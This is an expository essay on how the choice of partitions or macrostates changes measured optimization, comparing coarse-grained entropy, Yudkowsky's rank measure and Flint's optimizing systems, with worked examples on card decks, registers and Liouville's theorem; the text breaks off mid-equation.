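# How the choice of macrostates changes measured optimization

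## Microstates, macrostates and ways of measuring optimization

Optimization, in the broad sense used by people who study goal-directed systems, is a process that brings part of the world into a narrow range of conditions it would rarely reach by chance. For example, builders turn scattered lumber into a house, and a strong chess player steers many different middle games towards checkmate. Several writers have tried to measure optimization, usually in bits, by asking either how improbable the outcome was or how far the spread of possible states has narrowed. Both methods require counting states, and the count depends on which differences between states one chooses to record. Physicists found the same dependence in entropy long before anyone tried to measure optimization, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

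### Grouping the orders of a deck

A *microstate* is a complete specification of a system's state. For a shuffled deck of 52 cards, it is the exact order of the cards, and there are 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10^67. Suppose an observer wants to know only whether the upper 26 cards are all red. This question divides the orders into two groups. Such a division is a *partition*, which splits the microstates into non-overlapping cells that together include all of them. Each cell is a *macrostate*, a set of microstates that the observer treats as the same. The two macrostates here differ greatly in size, since only about one order in 5 × 10^14 has all the red cards on top.

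A *macrovariable* is a quantity whose values define the cells, such as the pressure or temperature of a gas. For the deck, one macrovariable is the number of red cards in the upper half, which runs from 0 to 26 and so gives 27 cells. This partition is a *refinement* of "reds on top or not", because it keeps the "reds on top" cell and divides the other cell into 26. Merging those 26 cells again is a *coarsening*. Many pairs of partitions are not related in either way. For example, whether the ace of spades is in the upper half also splits the orders into two cells, but dividing or merging those cells cannot produce "reds on top or not".

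The same definitions hold for a gas, with volume in place of counting. Schindler (2020), in *Basics of observational entropy*, takes a microstate to be a point in phase space (one exact list of every particle's position and momentum) and a "coarse-graining", the physicist's usual word for a partition, to be a set of disjoint regions that fill that space. The mathematics doesn't restrict which regions an observer may pick. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, a primer written as groundwork for a theory of optimization, likewise says that a macrostate could in theory be any subset of the microstates, though people usually choose one for some property they can observe at large scale.

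### Three entropies

Entropy, in the primer's terms, is the number of bits it takes to single out one state from the others. One can picture each bit as the answer to a yes/no question that halves the remaining possibilities. For a well-shuffled deck that means log₂ 52!, or about 225.6 questions. When some microstates are likelier than others, the average runs over their probabilities. Writing $q(x)$ for the probability of microstate $x$, the *fine-grained entropy* is

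$$H_{\text{fine}} = -\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2 q(x).$$

This formula does not use a partition. Physicists call the quantity Gibbs entropy, and *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version* (2019) describes it as a property of a state (here, the probability distribution) rather than of a coarse-graining.

An observer who records only cells needs something else. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the system is in cell $i$. The *cell entropy* is the same formula applied to the cells:

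$$H_{\text{cell}} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Cell entropy doesn't account for how many microstates each cell holds, so it can be badly misleading. With the partition "reds on top or not", a well-shuffled deck has a cell entropy of less than a trillionth of a bit, because the reds are almost certainly not all on top. Yet the order of the cards is as uncertain as possible.

The *coarse-grained entropy* repairs this by adding the average logarithm of cell size. With $V_i$ for the number of microstates in cell $i$,

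$$S = \sum_i p_i\,(-\log_2 p_i + \log_2 V_i).$$

Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, derive $S$ from what the observer cannot distinguish. Someone who can't tell the microstates within a cell apart has no reason to favour any of them, and so gives each one the probability $p_i/V_i$. The ordinary entropy of that flattened distribution is $S$. The cell-entropy term is the observer's uncertainty about which cell a measurement would find, and the size term is the average uncertainty about the microstate that would remain afterwards. Šafránek and colleagues argue that neither term is enough alone, because each is more informative about the measurement than about the system. With M cells, the cell entropy cannot exceed log M whatever the system is like, and if every cell holds a single microstate, the size term is zero for every distribution.

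The difference between the entropies is clearest when the microstate is known exactly. The fine-grained entropy is then zero, while the coarse-grained entropy is the logarithm of the number of microstates in its cell. Under the two-cell partition, the coarse-grained entropy of any particular order with the reds on top is log₂(26! × 26!), or about 176.8 bits.

A small case shows all three at once. Let a system have eight microstates, numbered 1 to 8, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for the first four and zero for the rest. Its fine-grained entropy is 1.75 bits. Now group the microstates in pairs. The cells have probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, which gives a cell entropy of 0.81 bits, and every cell holds two microstates, which adds one bit more. Other partitions of the same distribution give other values:

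| Partition | Cell entropy | Average log₂ of cell size | Coarse-grained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in one cell | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 0.81 | 1 | 1.81 |
| Every microstate in its own cell | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Odd numbers and even numbers | 0.95 | 2 | 2.95 |

In the first four rows, each partition refines the one above it, and the coarse-grained entropy falls or stays the same at each step. Schindler gives the general rule that refining a partition never raises the coarse-grained entropy, which can't fall below the fine-grained entropy. The cell entropy rises from 0 to 1.75 over the same rows. The odd/even partition has two cells of four microstates, like the split into 1–4 and 5–8, but its coarse-grained entropy is almost a full bit higher because knowing whether the number is odd gives very little information about where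 the probability lies.

*Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses the quantum version of the two-term formula and states that the result depends on the chosen coarse-graining. It uses a coarse-graining that records how energy is spread through space for local relaxation, and one that records only the occupation of global energy levels for systems under an outside drive.

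### Optimization as a rare outcome

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a measure that needs two ingredients: a preference ordering over outcomes, and a way of measuring sets of outcomes, which for a finite set can be plain counting. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divide by the total, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

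$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes}}$$

This is the *rank measure*. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best gives 3 bits and the worst gives none. If the outcomes are not equally likely without optimization, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least this well without it. Only the order of the outcomes matters, so the second best of eight scores 2 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the third.

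Ties in a preference ordering also affect measured optimization, because they group outcomes into cells. Suppose we toss three coins and prefer more heads to fewer. Three heads is one of eight outcomes, so it scores 3 bits. An outcome with exactly two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight outcomes have at least two heads.

One reader objected that the number has little to do with difficulty. A few lines of code can write out ten million bits with no two neighbours different, but only two strings qualify (all ones and all zeros), so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so writing a song scores lower, though it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the pattern, and that it would be the harder one for a searcher submitting random strings to a black box. In his view, human impressiveness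 is a more complicated notion that has to build on the simpler one. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means the rank measure gives the size of the target and not the effort needed to hit it.

Another problem is that the preference ordering can be chosen after the outcome is known. After thirty coin flips, one can claim that some mind wanted whatever string appeared, which gives a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard, borrowed from data compression, is that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what one observes. The coin-flip claim does not shorten it, because describing the supposed preference takes as many bits as describing the string.

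Yudkowsky also connects the measure to entropy. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved, and nobody knows its position. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Because nobody cares about the photon, the world's entropy has fallen relative to the preference ordering, though its physical entropy has not. He adds that this works only because preferences divide the universe into variables one cares about and everything else, which is a choice of macrovariables.

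### Optimization as a funnel

The other family of measures drops the ordering. Daniel C, in a post on algorithmic thermodynamics, frames optimization as a reduction of entropy, from a broad distribution over starting states to a tight one over final states. The lumber might lie anywhere at the start and ends up as the house in the architect's plans. The *entropy-drop measure* is then simply

$$\text{optimization} = S(\text{start}) - S(\text{end}).$$

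If a system starts in one of eight equally likely states and ends in one of two equally likely states, its entropy falls by 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

The entropy drop can differ from the rank measure. If the two final states are the two worst of the eight, the entropy drop is still 2 bits, while the rank measure gives either 0 or about 0.2 bits. If the system starts in the best state and stays there, the rank measure gives 3 bits and the entropy drop is 0. The formula also doesn't specify which entropy to use, and the choice matters. Daniel C points out that no such drop can happen in the world as a whole, so the drop must be confined to part of it.

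Alex Flint, another writer on AI alignment, defines an *optimizing system* without using a number. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its estimate to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because shifting one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify either, because the target set, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin. Flint's definition focuses mainly on robustness, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final configuration is. It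 also considers the system as a whole, with no separate optimizer acting on it from outside.

Calling a basin "broad" or a target set "small" already requires a way to measure size. A ball in a valley can start anywhere along a ten-metre stretch and finish within a few centimetres of the bottom, but both stretches contain infinitely many points. Calling the second smaller means measuring length, and using a different coordinate for position could change the ratio between them. Counting discrete configurations doesn't solve the problem either. An early reader of Flint's definition pointed out that one can describe any system with extra dummy variables that the dynamics always reset to zero. Each binary dummy variable doubles the number of configurations in the basin and leaves the target set unchanged, so with enough of them any system looks like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

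Flint's example of the universe shows that the way states are counted can change how strongly a system appears to optimize. The universe is heading for thermal equilibrium, but Flint rates it an extremely weak optimizing system at best, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to equilibrium. If each temperature profile is counted as a single state instead, the uniform profile is one among a vast number, so the approach to equilibrium would be strong optimization.

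The primer on abstract entropy responds to this problem by calling entropy subjective in that it depends on an agreed strategy for describing states, and objective in that the strategy then fixes the number. The physicist E. T. Jaynes similarly held that entropy belongs to a description. But agreement may be harder to reach than the primer suggests, because observers differ in what they can do. In a passage it flags as speculative, *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles* (2025) calls a state low in entropy if some "reasonable" measurement reveals it to be so. On this definition, what counts as reasonable depends on the observer, and anyone who can carry out the revealing measurement may be able to extract resources from the system that others cannot.

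Suppose a dealer separates the red cards from the black and puts the reds on top. One observer records only the colours, and another records only which heart is nearest the top. If two observers group the same states differently, do they measure different amounts of optimization, and is either of them wrong?

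## How a partition enters the count of bits

The two observers of the dealer's deck get different numbers, though neither makes an arithmetic mistake. If the goal is to have the reds on top, 26! × 26! of the 52! orders meet it, and minus the base-2 logarithm of that share is about 48.8 bits. The observer who records the colours can tell that the dealer succeeded and can calculate this figure. The other records only which heart lies nearest the top, which divides the orders into thirteen cells of equal size. Every cell contains some orders with the reds on top and far more without, so this record doesn't distinguish a sorted deck from a shuffled one and gives no grounds for crediting the dealer with any bits.

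Now suppose the first observer counts just two outcomes, "reds on top" and "reds not on top". The dealer has reached the better of the two, which is 1 bit. The deck, the goal and the observer's ability to recognize success are the same as before, but the weights are different. Weighting each cell by the number of orders in it gives 48.8 bits, and weighting both cells equally gives 1 bit.

A partition therefore affects the rank measure through the list of outcomes, since all the microstates in a cell count as one outcome, and through the weight of each cell. Yudkowsky's definition leaves open what the outcomes are. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, a forum post that builds on his measure, holds that one can measure optimization only relative to a set of configurations, an event space, a probability measure and one or more objective functions. The event space is the collection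 of sets that have a probability. For a finite system, choosing it amounts to choosing a partition, because the sets with a probability are then the cells and their unions. The probability measure gives each cell its weight.

The post instead uses "macrostate" to mean the set of all configurations at least as good as a given one. These sets are nested, so they are not the cells of a partition. The rank measure takes the logarithm of their size.

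### Sixteen ranked outcomes

Suppose a system has sixteen equally likely microstates, ranked from best to worst without ties. A process that reaches the best one scores log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A process that reaches the eighth best scores 1 bit, because half of the microstates are at least that good. The table gives the scores under four partitions, first counting every cell as one outcome and then weighting each cell by its size.

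| Partition | Best reached, counting cells | Best reached, by size | Eighth best reached, counting cells | Eighth best reached, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen single microstates | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four blocks of four | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Top eight merged, the rest single | 3.17 | 1 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Best alone, other fifteen merged | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With four equal blocks, the process lands in the best block, and both methods give 2 bits. The observer loses the other 2 bits because they can't distinguish the best outcome from the three below it.

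Merging the top eight outcomes leaves nine cells, so counting cells gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Weighting by size gives only 1 bit, because a random pick would land in the top cell half the time. Counting gives the lower figure when the best outcome is alone and the other fifteen are merged. It gives 1 bit, although a random pick would succeed only once in sixteen tries. Weighting by size gives the full 4 bits, which is right, since this observer can pick out the best outcome exactly and the merging blurs only outcomes that the process avoided.

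The gap between the two methods has a simple form. Call the cells at least as good as the one reached the *top cells*. The reading by counting exceeds the reading by size by

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{average size of the top cells}}{\text{average size of all cells}}.$$

For the third partition the averages are 8 and 16/9, a gap of 2.17 bits, and for the fourth they are 1 and 8, a gap of −3 bits. So counting exaggerates an achievement when the observer's categories are broad where the process succeeds and narrow elsewhere. It understates an achievement in the reverse case, which may be more common, because people tend to name a success precisely and lump the failures together.

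### Why merging cells adds no bits when size counts

In the columns by size, no partition gives more than the single microstates do. This holds generally, as long as every cell is a consecutive block of the ranking. Suppose there are N microstates and a process reaches outcome x. Let U be the set made by joining x's cell and all the cells above it. Because the cells are consecutive blocks, U runs without a gap from the best outcome down to the worst member of x's cell, and the reading by size is

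$$\log_2 \frac{N}{|U|},$$

where |U| is the number of microstates in U. Now coarsen the partition. The cell that contains x either stays as it was or absorbs some neighbours, so its worst member either stays in place or gives way to one further down the ranking. U keeps every member it had and may gain more. Since |U| can't shrink and N is fixed, the reading can't rise. If it falls, it falls by the logarithm of the factor by which U has grown.

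The rank measure on the microstates is therefore the most bits an observer can count by merging neighbours in the ranking. Observers can get different counts below that limit, depending on how coarsely they group. *Introduction to abstract entropy* similarly notes that entropy has a lower limit for any description that still tells the states apart, so "the subjectivity only goes so far".

The proof requires only that a merged cell's size equal the total size of its parts. Default probabilities, the chances of each outcome without the optimizer, also add in this way, so the result holds for them too. Cell counts do not, because two merged cells count as one. Merging cells ranked below the outcome reached therefore shortens the list and lowers the reading. Merging cells ranked at or above it can reduce the fraction of cells that count as successful, which raises the reading. In the table, the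 reading for the process that reaches the eighth-best outcome rises from 1 bit to 3.17 when the observer stops distinguishing the top eight.

Splitting cells can inflate the count in the same way. A reader's comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several proposed measures, gives an extreme example. If the best outcome is "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and the outcomes ranked below it are a vast number of different ways of breaking them, then anything that happens appears to be the work of a superb optimizer. The commenter concluded that a measure must start from some prior over what would have happened otherwise. With such a prior, the extra entries no longer inflate the count, because their total probability is almost zero however many there are.

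The ceiling applies to the reading for a single outcome, not to the difference between two readings. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* measures the "work" of an optimization process as the reading at the end minus the reading at the start. On the sixteen microstates, moving from the eighth best outcome to the best is 4 − 1 = 3 bits of work. With the top eight merged, it is 0 bits by size, because the process never leaves its cell. With the best alone and the rest merged, it is 4 bits, more than on the microstates, because the observer can no longer tell that the process started halfway up. The entropy-drop measure is also a difference between two readings, and it too can rise when an observer coarsens.

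### Where the weights come from

Weighting by size assumes that the microstates are already settled and that each is equally likely by default. This is uncontroversial for cards but not for a room, as an example in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows. A robot tidies a room that its owner describes with two states, tidy and untidy. The owner is almost sure that the room would stay untidy without the robot and gives "tidy" a default probability of 1/2048, so the robot's success scores 11 bits. Treating the two states as equally likely would give 1 bit. Counting the physical arrangements of everything in the room would presumably give far more than 11, since most ways of arranging the objects are not tidy.

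The robot's score rises with the owner's confidence that the room would have stayed untidy without it. If the owner had given "tidy" a probability of 1/4096, the same cleaning would score 12 bits. One reader found it strange that a fact about the robot should depend on a probability in someone's head, and worried that an observer who knew everything would find no optimization anywhere, because nothing would be surprising. The post's defender replied that the bits measure the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the robot, so they don't vanish when an observer knows everything that happened. A controlled experiment can replace the imagined comparison, by setting up the messy room twice and putting the robot in only once.

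The experiment would supply a default but wouldn't determine the partition, because someone has to decide which rooms count as tidy before recording how often they occur. Two people who agree on every physical fact about the trials but disagree about whether a room with a stack of books on the floor is tidy will report different frequencies, and so different numbers of bits.

Another reader argued that finding the default distribution is the entire problem, since the probabilities of getting a taco in a desert and in Berkeley already contain most of what one hoped to learn about how hard the task is. That is a good objection if the aim is to measure difficulty. The rank measure has a narrower purpose, and the default is one of its inputs, like the goal.

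### Goals that cut across cells

Every partition so far has respected the ranking, but many partitions don't. Suppose sixteen equally likely microstates are numbered from 0 to 15 and the goal is an even number. Eight of the sixteen qualify, so reaching one scores 1 bit. If the observer's instrument groups the numbers into the pairs {0,1}, {2,3} and so on up to {14,15}, each pair holds one success and one failure. When the system is at 6, the observer learns only that it is at 6 or 7.

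No cell or combination of cells matches the goal, so the even numbers are not an event in this observer's event space and have no probability. The best available substitute is the smallest set of cells that covers every even number. That set is all eight pairs, so the reading is log₂(16/16), or 0 bits. The opposite substitute is the largest set of cells lying wholly within the goal. No cell does, so the share is zero and the reading is infinite. The true value of 1 bit lies between these two readings, neither of which is useful.

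The error doesn't come from the number of cells, since splitting the numbers into evens and odds leaves only two cells and still gives the correct reading of exactly 1 bit. Most goals match a partition only partly. If the target is {0, 1, 2}, the microstates give log₂(16/3), about 2.4 bits. With pairs, we can approximate the target with {0,1} and {2,3} together, which gives 2 bits, or with {0,1} alone, which gives 3 bits.

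Covering the target is the cautious choice, and it preserves the ceiling for any partition. A set of coarser cells that covers the target also contains the smallest covering set of finer cells, so coarsening never shrinks the cover or raises the measured optimization. But an observer with the wrong macrovariables may measure no optimization when there is a lot. Yudkowsky notes that optimization would be futile for a mind with "maxentropy preferences", whose wants are scattered with no pattern over the states of the world. The even numbers do have a pattern, since they depend on a single binary digit, but grouping the numbers into pairs discards that digit and keeps the other three.

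In some cases the goal doesn't exist until someone chooses a partition. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post on measures that use only a ranking, gives the example of a gas in a container, with higher-entropy states ranked as better. The gas starts with one type of molecule in each half and moves up the ranking as it mixes. But every exact microstate has a fine-grained entropy of zero, so without a partition all the states tie and every outcome scores 0 bits. With a partition, the gas resembles Flint's universe on its way to thermal equilibrium. Its score is still close to 0 bits if cells are weighted by size, but it can be large if each cell counts equally.

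### Ranking mixed cells by expected utility

A ranking of microstates isn't always enough to rank mixed cells by how good they are overall, which would be an alternative to covering the target. Suppose one cell contains the best and fourth best outcomes, and another contains the second and third best. Which cell is better depends on how much the outcomes differ in value, which a ranking doesn't specify. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds the same problem for agents whose actions have uncertain results, and argues that comparing such agents requires a numerical value for each state.

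Utilities are the usual numbers for expressing how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to build them into the measure by taking the share of the default expected utility (the probability-weighted average), measured upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. But the worst outcome on the list may have no chance of occurring, and such an outcome shouldn't affect the reading. Four equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 1 bit for reaching the top. Adding an impossible outcome with utility −1000 raises the reading to very nearly 2 bits. The post says that such additions can push the reading arbitrarily low, but the formula moves it up towards the rank measure.

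A commenter on the post suggested measuring optimization by how rare, in bits, the achieved expected utility was under the distribution before optimization. If utilities initially follow a bell curve and optimization raises the expectation by one standard deviation, the prior chance of doing at least that well was about 0.158, or roughly 2.65 bits. Yudkowsky had sketched a related idea, which scores a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. The commenter claimed that the new measure did not change when irrelevant states were added or when states were split or merged. Another reader replied that it was just Yudkowsky's measure again, since it kept only the order of the outcomes, and the commenter agreed.

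They conceded slightly too much. The two measures agree when the process ends in one definite outcome, but they can differ when it ends in a gamble. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, worth 0 to 7. An even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 3.5. Four of the eight outcomes are better than that, so the gamble scores 1 bit. If the best outcome is worth 700 instead, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the gamble is now worth 350. Only one outcome is at least that good, so the gamble scores 3 bits.

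The claim about splitting and merging is true when the states involved have equal utility. In the earlier example, four outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4, so reaching the top one scores 2 bits. If we split the top outcome into two versions, both worth 3 and each with probability 1/8, the chance of doing at least as well is still 1/4, so the score is still 2 bits. Plain counting would give only 1.3 bits, because two of the five outcomes are now successes. The proposal does fix this problem with plain counting.

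Averaging utility within each cell can distort the count of bits when the merged states differ in value. Suppose four equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a process reaches the best one, which scores 2 bits. If the two worst outcomes are merged and the two best are merged, the cells have average utilities of 0.5 and 2.5. The probability of reaching the upper cell was 1/2, so the same process now scores 1 bit. This loss is no worse than the rank measure's, but averaging can also create bits. If the utilities are instead 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the worst outcome is merged with the best, that cell has an average of 5 and the other an average of 1.5. A process that ends in the worst outcome is then in the better cell and scores 1 bit, although it scores 0 bits on the microstates.

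## Why the finest description of a reversible system shows no optimization

Merging states can hide bits of optimization or create them. One way to avoid this is to follow the exact microstates, which works well enough with the rank measure. But if nothing outside a system affects it and its dynamics are reversible, its fine-grained entropy never falls, so the entropy-drop measure gives zero whatever the system does.

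### Distinct states stay distinct

Dynamics are *reversible* when the present microstate determines the past as well as the future. Two different microstates can then never lead to the same later one, because that later microstate would have two possible pasts. In a finite system, each step therefore just rearranges the list of microstates. Moving the top card of a deck to the bottom is reversible, since no two of the 52! orders lead to the same new order. Sorting the deck is not reversible for the cards alone, because every starting order ends as the same sorted one.

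A reversible system only rearranges probabilities among microstates, so its fine-grained entropy can't change. If a microstate has probability 1/2 now, the microstate it leads to has probability 1/2 a moment later. The entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which microstates have them.

Reversibility also rules out Flint's funnel, in which a system moves from a large basin into a small target set and stays there. Suppose a finite reversible system never leaves a target set of 100 microstates once it is inside. Those 100 microstates lead to 100 different microstates, all within the set, so no microstate outside the set can lead into it. The system can be in the target only if it started there. This is why, as Daniel C points out, entropy can fall only in part of the world.

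The rank measure doesn't vanish in the same way, because a reversible system may end in its best microstate and score the maximum. But if every microstate is equally likely at the start, every microstate is equally likely at the end, so the chance of scoring k bits or more is at most 1 in 2^k, as it is for a random draw.

### Liouville's theorem

For a continuous system, such as a gas or a swinging pendulum, the corresponding result is Liouville's theorem. It states that a region of phase space keeps its volume as every point in it moves according to Hamilton's equations. For one particle with position $x$, momentum $p$ and energy function $E(x,p)$, these equations are

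$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}.$$

The proof in the online post *Liouville’s Theorem and the Second Law* follows a tiny rectangle of phase space. Over a short time $dt$, its width grows by the factor $1 + \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x\,\partial p}dt$ and its height by the factor $1 - \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x\,\partial p}dt$. The product is 1, apart from a term in $dt^2$ that becomes negligible as the time step shrinks. The rectangle may also lean into a parallelogram, which doesn't change its area.

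For example, suppose a 1 kg particle on a frictionless track has a position between 0 and 1 metre and a velocity between 0 and 1 metre per second. Ten seconds later it may be anywhere from 0 to 11 metres along the track. The region of possible states has become a thin slanted strip, but its area is still 1 in these units. If we learn the particle's position, we know its velocity to within 0.1 metres per second. Someone who remembers only the overall ranges of position and velocity would replace the strip with an 11-by-1 rectangle and calculate that the uncertainty had grown by log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

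In a system with many particles, the region folds into a shape far more complicated than a strip. The post explains the second law of thermodynamics by saying that a coarse description can't resolve the thin strands, so it includes the gaps between them. A comment on *Liouville’s Theorem and the Second Law* instead describes the information as no longer "actionable", meaning that nobody has a method for doing anything useful with it, such as charging a battery.

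This result has troubled physicists for over a century. McGlynn (2025) points out that when a gas expands freely into empty space, its fine-grained entropy can't change, but its thermodynamic entropy increases. If the volume doubles, the increase is one bit per molecule. Ding and Cates (2025) write that this conflict has confounded attempts to find an entropy that is computable from the evolving distribution and matches thermodynamic entropy both in and out of equilibrium.

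Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, report that some authors have responded by deciding that the usual wording of the second law is exaggerated, and others by deciding that Liouville's equation is the wrong description of how the distribution evolves. Goldstein and colleagues favour Boltzmann's entropy, the logarithm of the volume of the macrostate that the system occupies. This entropy can increase, but defining it requires a partition into macrostates.

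Liouville's theorem applies to a ball settling at the bottom of a valley when the description includes the molecules of air and ground that the ball heats. The volume of possible states then stays constant. An equation with friction describes only the ball, and in that description friction shrinks the region of possible positions and momenta. If friction reduces the ball's momentum at a continuous rate of 10% per second, the region's area falls by a factor of e every ten seconds, or about 8.7 bits in a minute.

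### Exchanging two registers

A small original example shows how much measured optimization can vary with the choice of macrostates. Two registers, S and R, hold two bits each, so together they have sixteen microstates. At the start, S is equally likely to hold any of its four values and R holds 00. The dynamics swap the registers' contents, which is reversible because a second swap restores the initial state. The table gives the coarse-grained entropy in bits before and after the swap.

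| What the observer records | Start | End | Entropy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| R | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| First bit of S | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Which bits of S and R differ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both registers | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Recording S divides the microstates into four cells of four. At the start, the observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about the cell and 2 more about the microstate within it. At the end, S is certain to hold 00, so only the 2 bits of uncertainty within the cell remain. S has gone from four possible values to one, which looks like optimization.

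An observer who records only R sees a known value become random and measures −2 bits for the same exchange. An observer who records both registers uses the finest partition and must measure zero. A coarse partition can also give zero. For example, an observer who records only the positions at which the registers differ measures zero, because exchanging the registers leaves those positions unchanged.

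### How hidden information limits the drop

For a given partition, coarse-grained entropy can drop by at most the initial difference between it and fine-grained entropy. This bound is an original derivation, and it holds because coarse-grained entropy is never below fine-grained entropy, which is constant. According to *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, the two entropies are equal only if the partition separates microstates with different probabilities.

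Let $G$ be the gap between the two entropies:

$$G = S_{\text{coarse}} - H_{\text{fine}} = \sum_i p_i\,(\log_2 V_i - H_i),$$

where $H_i$ is the actual entropy of the microstate given that it lies in cell $i$. The gap is the average amount by which an observer who sees only the cell overstates the true uncertainty. In other words, it is the information hidden inside the cells.

The fine-grained entropy is the same at the start and the end, so it cancels when we take the difference:

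$$S_{\text{coarse}}(\text{start}) - S_{\text{coarse}}(\text{end}) = G_{\text{start}} - G_{\text{end}} \le G_{\text{start}}.$$

The last step holds because $G_{\text{end}}$ can't be negative. So a closed reversible system can't show more optimization than the amount of information the partition hid at the start.

An observer who records S starts with a gap of 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The hidden information is that R holds 00, and the exchange uses all of it. An observer who records only the first bit of S also starts with 2 hidden bits, but 1 bit is still hidden at the end (the second bit of S is now certainly 0), so the measured entropy drops by only 1 bit. An observer who records R starts with no hidden information, because all four values of S really are equally likely, so the entropy this observer measures can't fall under any reversible dynamics.

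In general, coarse-grained entropy can't fall if the probability is initially spread evenly within each cell. Goldstein and colleagues derive a related result for Boltzmann's entropy. If the dynamics carry all of one macrostate into another, the second must be at least as large, because the volume can't shrink, by Liouville's theorem.

Entropy can fall when the macrostates leave out information, as in the physicist Josef Loschmidt's classic objection to the second law. If a gas expands into double its volume and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the gas retraces its path and returns to half of the container. An observer who records only density and temperature sees an ordinary uniform gas lose one bit of entropy per molecule for no apparent reason. But the reversed velocities are related to the positions in a very specific way, and the bound implies that this hidden information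 is at least one bit per molecule. Jaynes similarly read an apparent decrease in entropy as a sign that someone was manipulating a variable that the description left out.

The bound doesn't apply to cell entropy. Suppose a system has four microstates, a, b, c and d, where a and b each have their own cell and c and d share one. The dynamics exchange a with c and b with d. If the system starts in a or b with equal probability, its cell entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, although no information was hidden within the cells at the start. This happens because the system moves into a larger cell. Coarse-grained entropy also counts the size of that cell, so it stays at 1 bit.

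### How far apart two readings can be

Cell entropy can give a wide range of readings for any process that moves a system into entirely new states. The following derivation is also original. Suppose a system starts in one of 2^k equally likely microstates and ends in one of 2^k others, with no microstate in both groups.

A partition that gives each starting microstate its own cell and merges all other microstates into one produces a drop of k bits, because the cell entropy is k at the start and 0 at the end. A partition that gives each end state its own cell and merges everything else produces a drop of −k bits. No partition can go beyond these values, since the cell entropy of 2^k equally likely microstates is always between 0 and k. Every whole number in between is also possible. Merging the starting microstates in pairs gives a drop of k − 1, merging them in fours gives k − 2, and so on.

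If ten random bits determine where a system starts, one observer can measure 10 bits of optimization and another −10. This can happen even when the groups overlap. In the register example, the microstate with 00 in both registers belongs to both groups, and the measurements still reach +2 and −2 bits.

Accounting for cell size doesn't remove the disagreement between partitions, and it can reverse the sign of the entropy change. Suppose a system with 1024 microstates starts in one of four equally likely microstates and ends in one of four others. If each starting microstate has its own cell and the other 1020 share one, the cell entropy falls by 2 bits. The coarse-grained entropy, which accounts for cell size, rises by almost 8 bits because the system ends in the large cell. If each end microstate has its own cell and the rest share one, the cell entropy rises by 2 bits and the coarse-grained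 entropy falls by almost 8. That fall is close to the rank measure's score for the goal of reaching one of the four end microstates, which is log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits.

The bound still holds here because merging 1020 microstates hides a lot of information. More generally, if the system has at least 4^k + 2^k microstates (20 for k = 2), some partition gives a coarse-grained drop of exactly k, and another gives −k.

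These partitions are as artificial as a preference made up after seeing the results of thirty coin flips, because you can draw the cells only if you already know where the system starts or where it will end.

### Where the entropy goes

People usually measure optimization in one part of the world, such as a house or a chessboard. Choosing a part also chooses a partition, in which two microstates belong to the same cell if they agree about that part, whatever the rest of the world is doing. In the register example, choosing the subsystem S means partitioning by S. Every cell contains as many microstates as there are states of everything outside S, so the coarse-grained entropy is the subsystem's own entropy plus a constant, and both fall by the same number of bits.

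The measured change in entropy depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The contents of a refrigerator lose entropy as they cool, but the entropy of the whole kitchen increases because the coils at the back release heat into the room.

Suppose we divide a closed system into S and everything else, R. Their entropies satisfy

$$H(S) + H(R) - I(S;R) = H(\text{both}),$$

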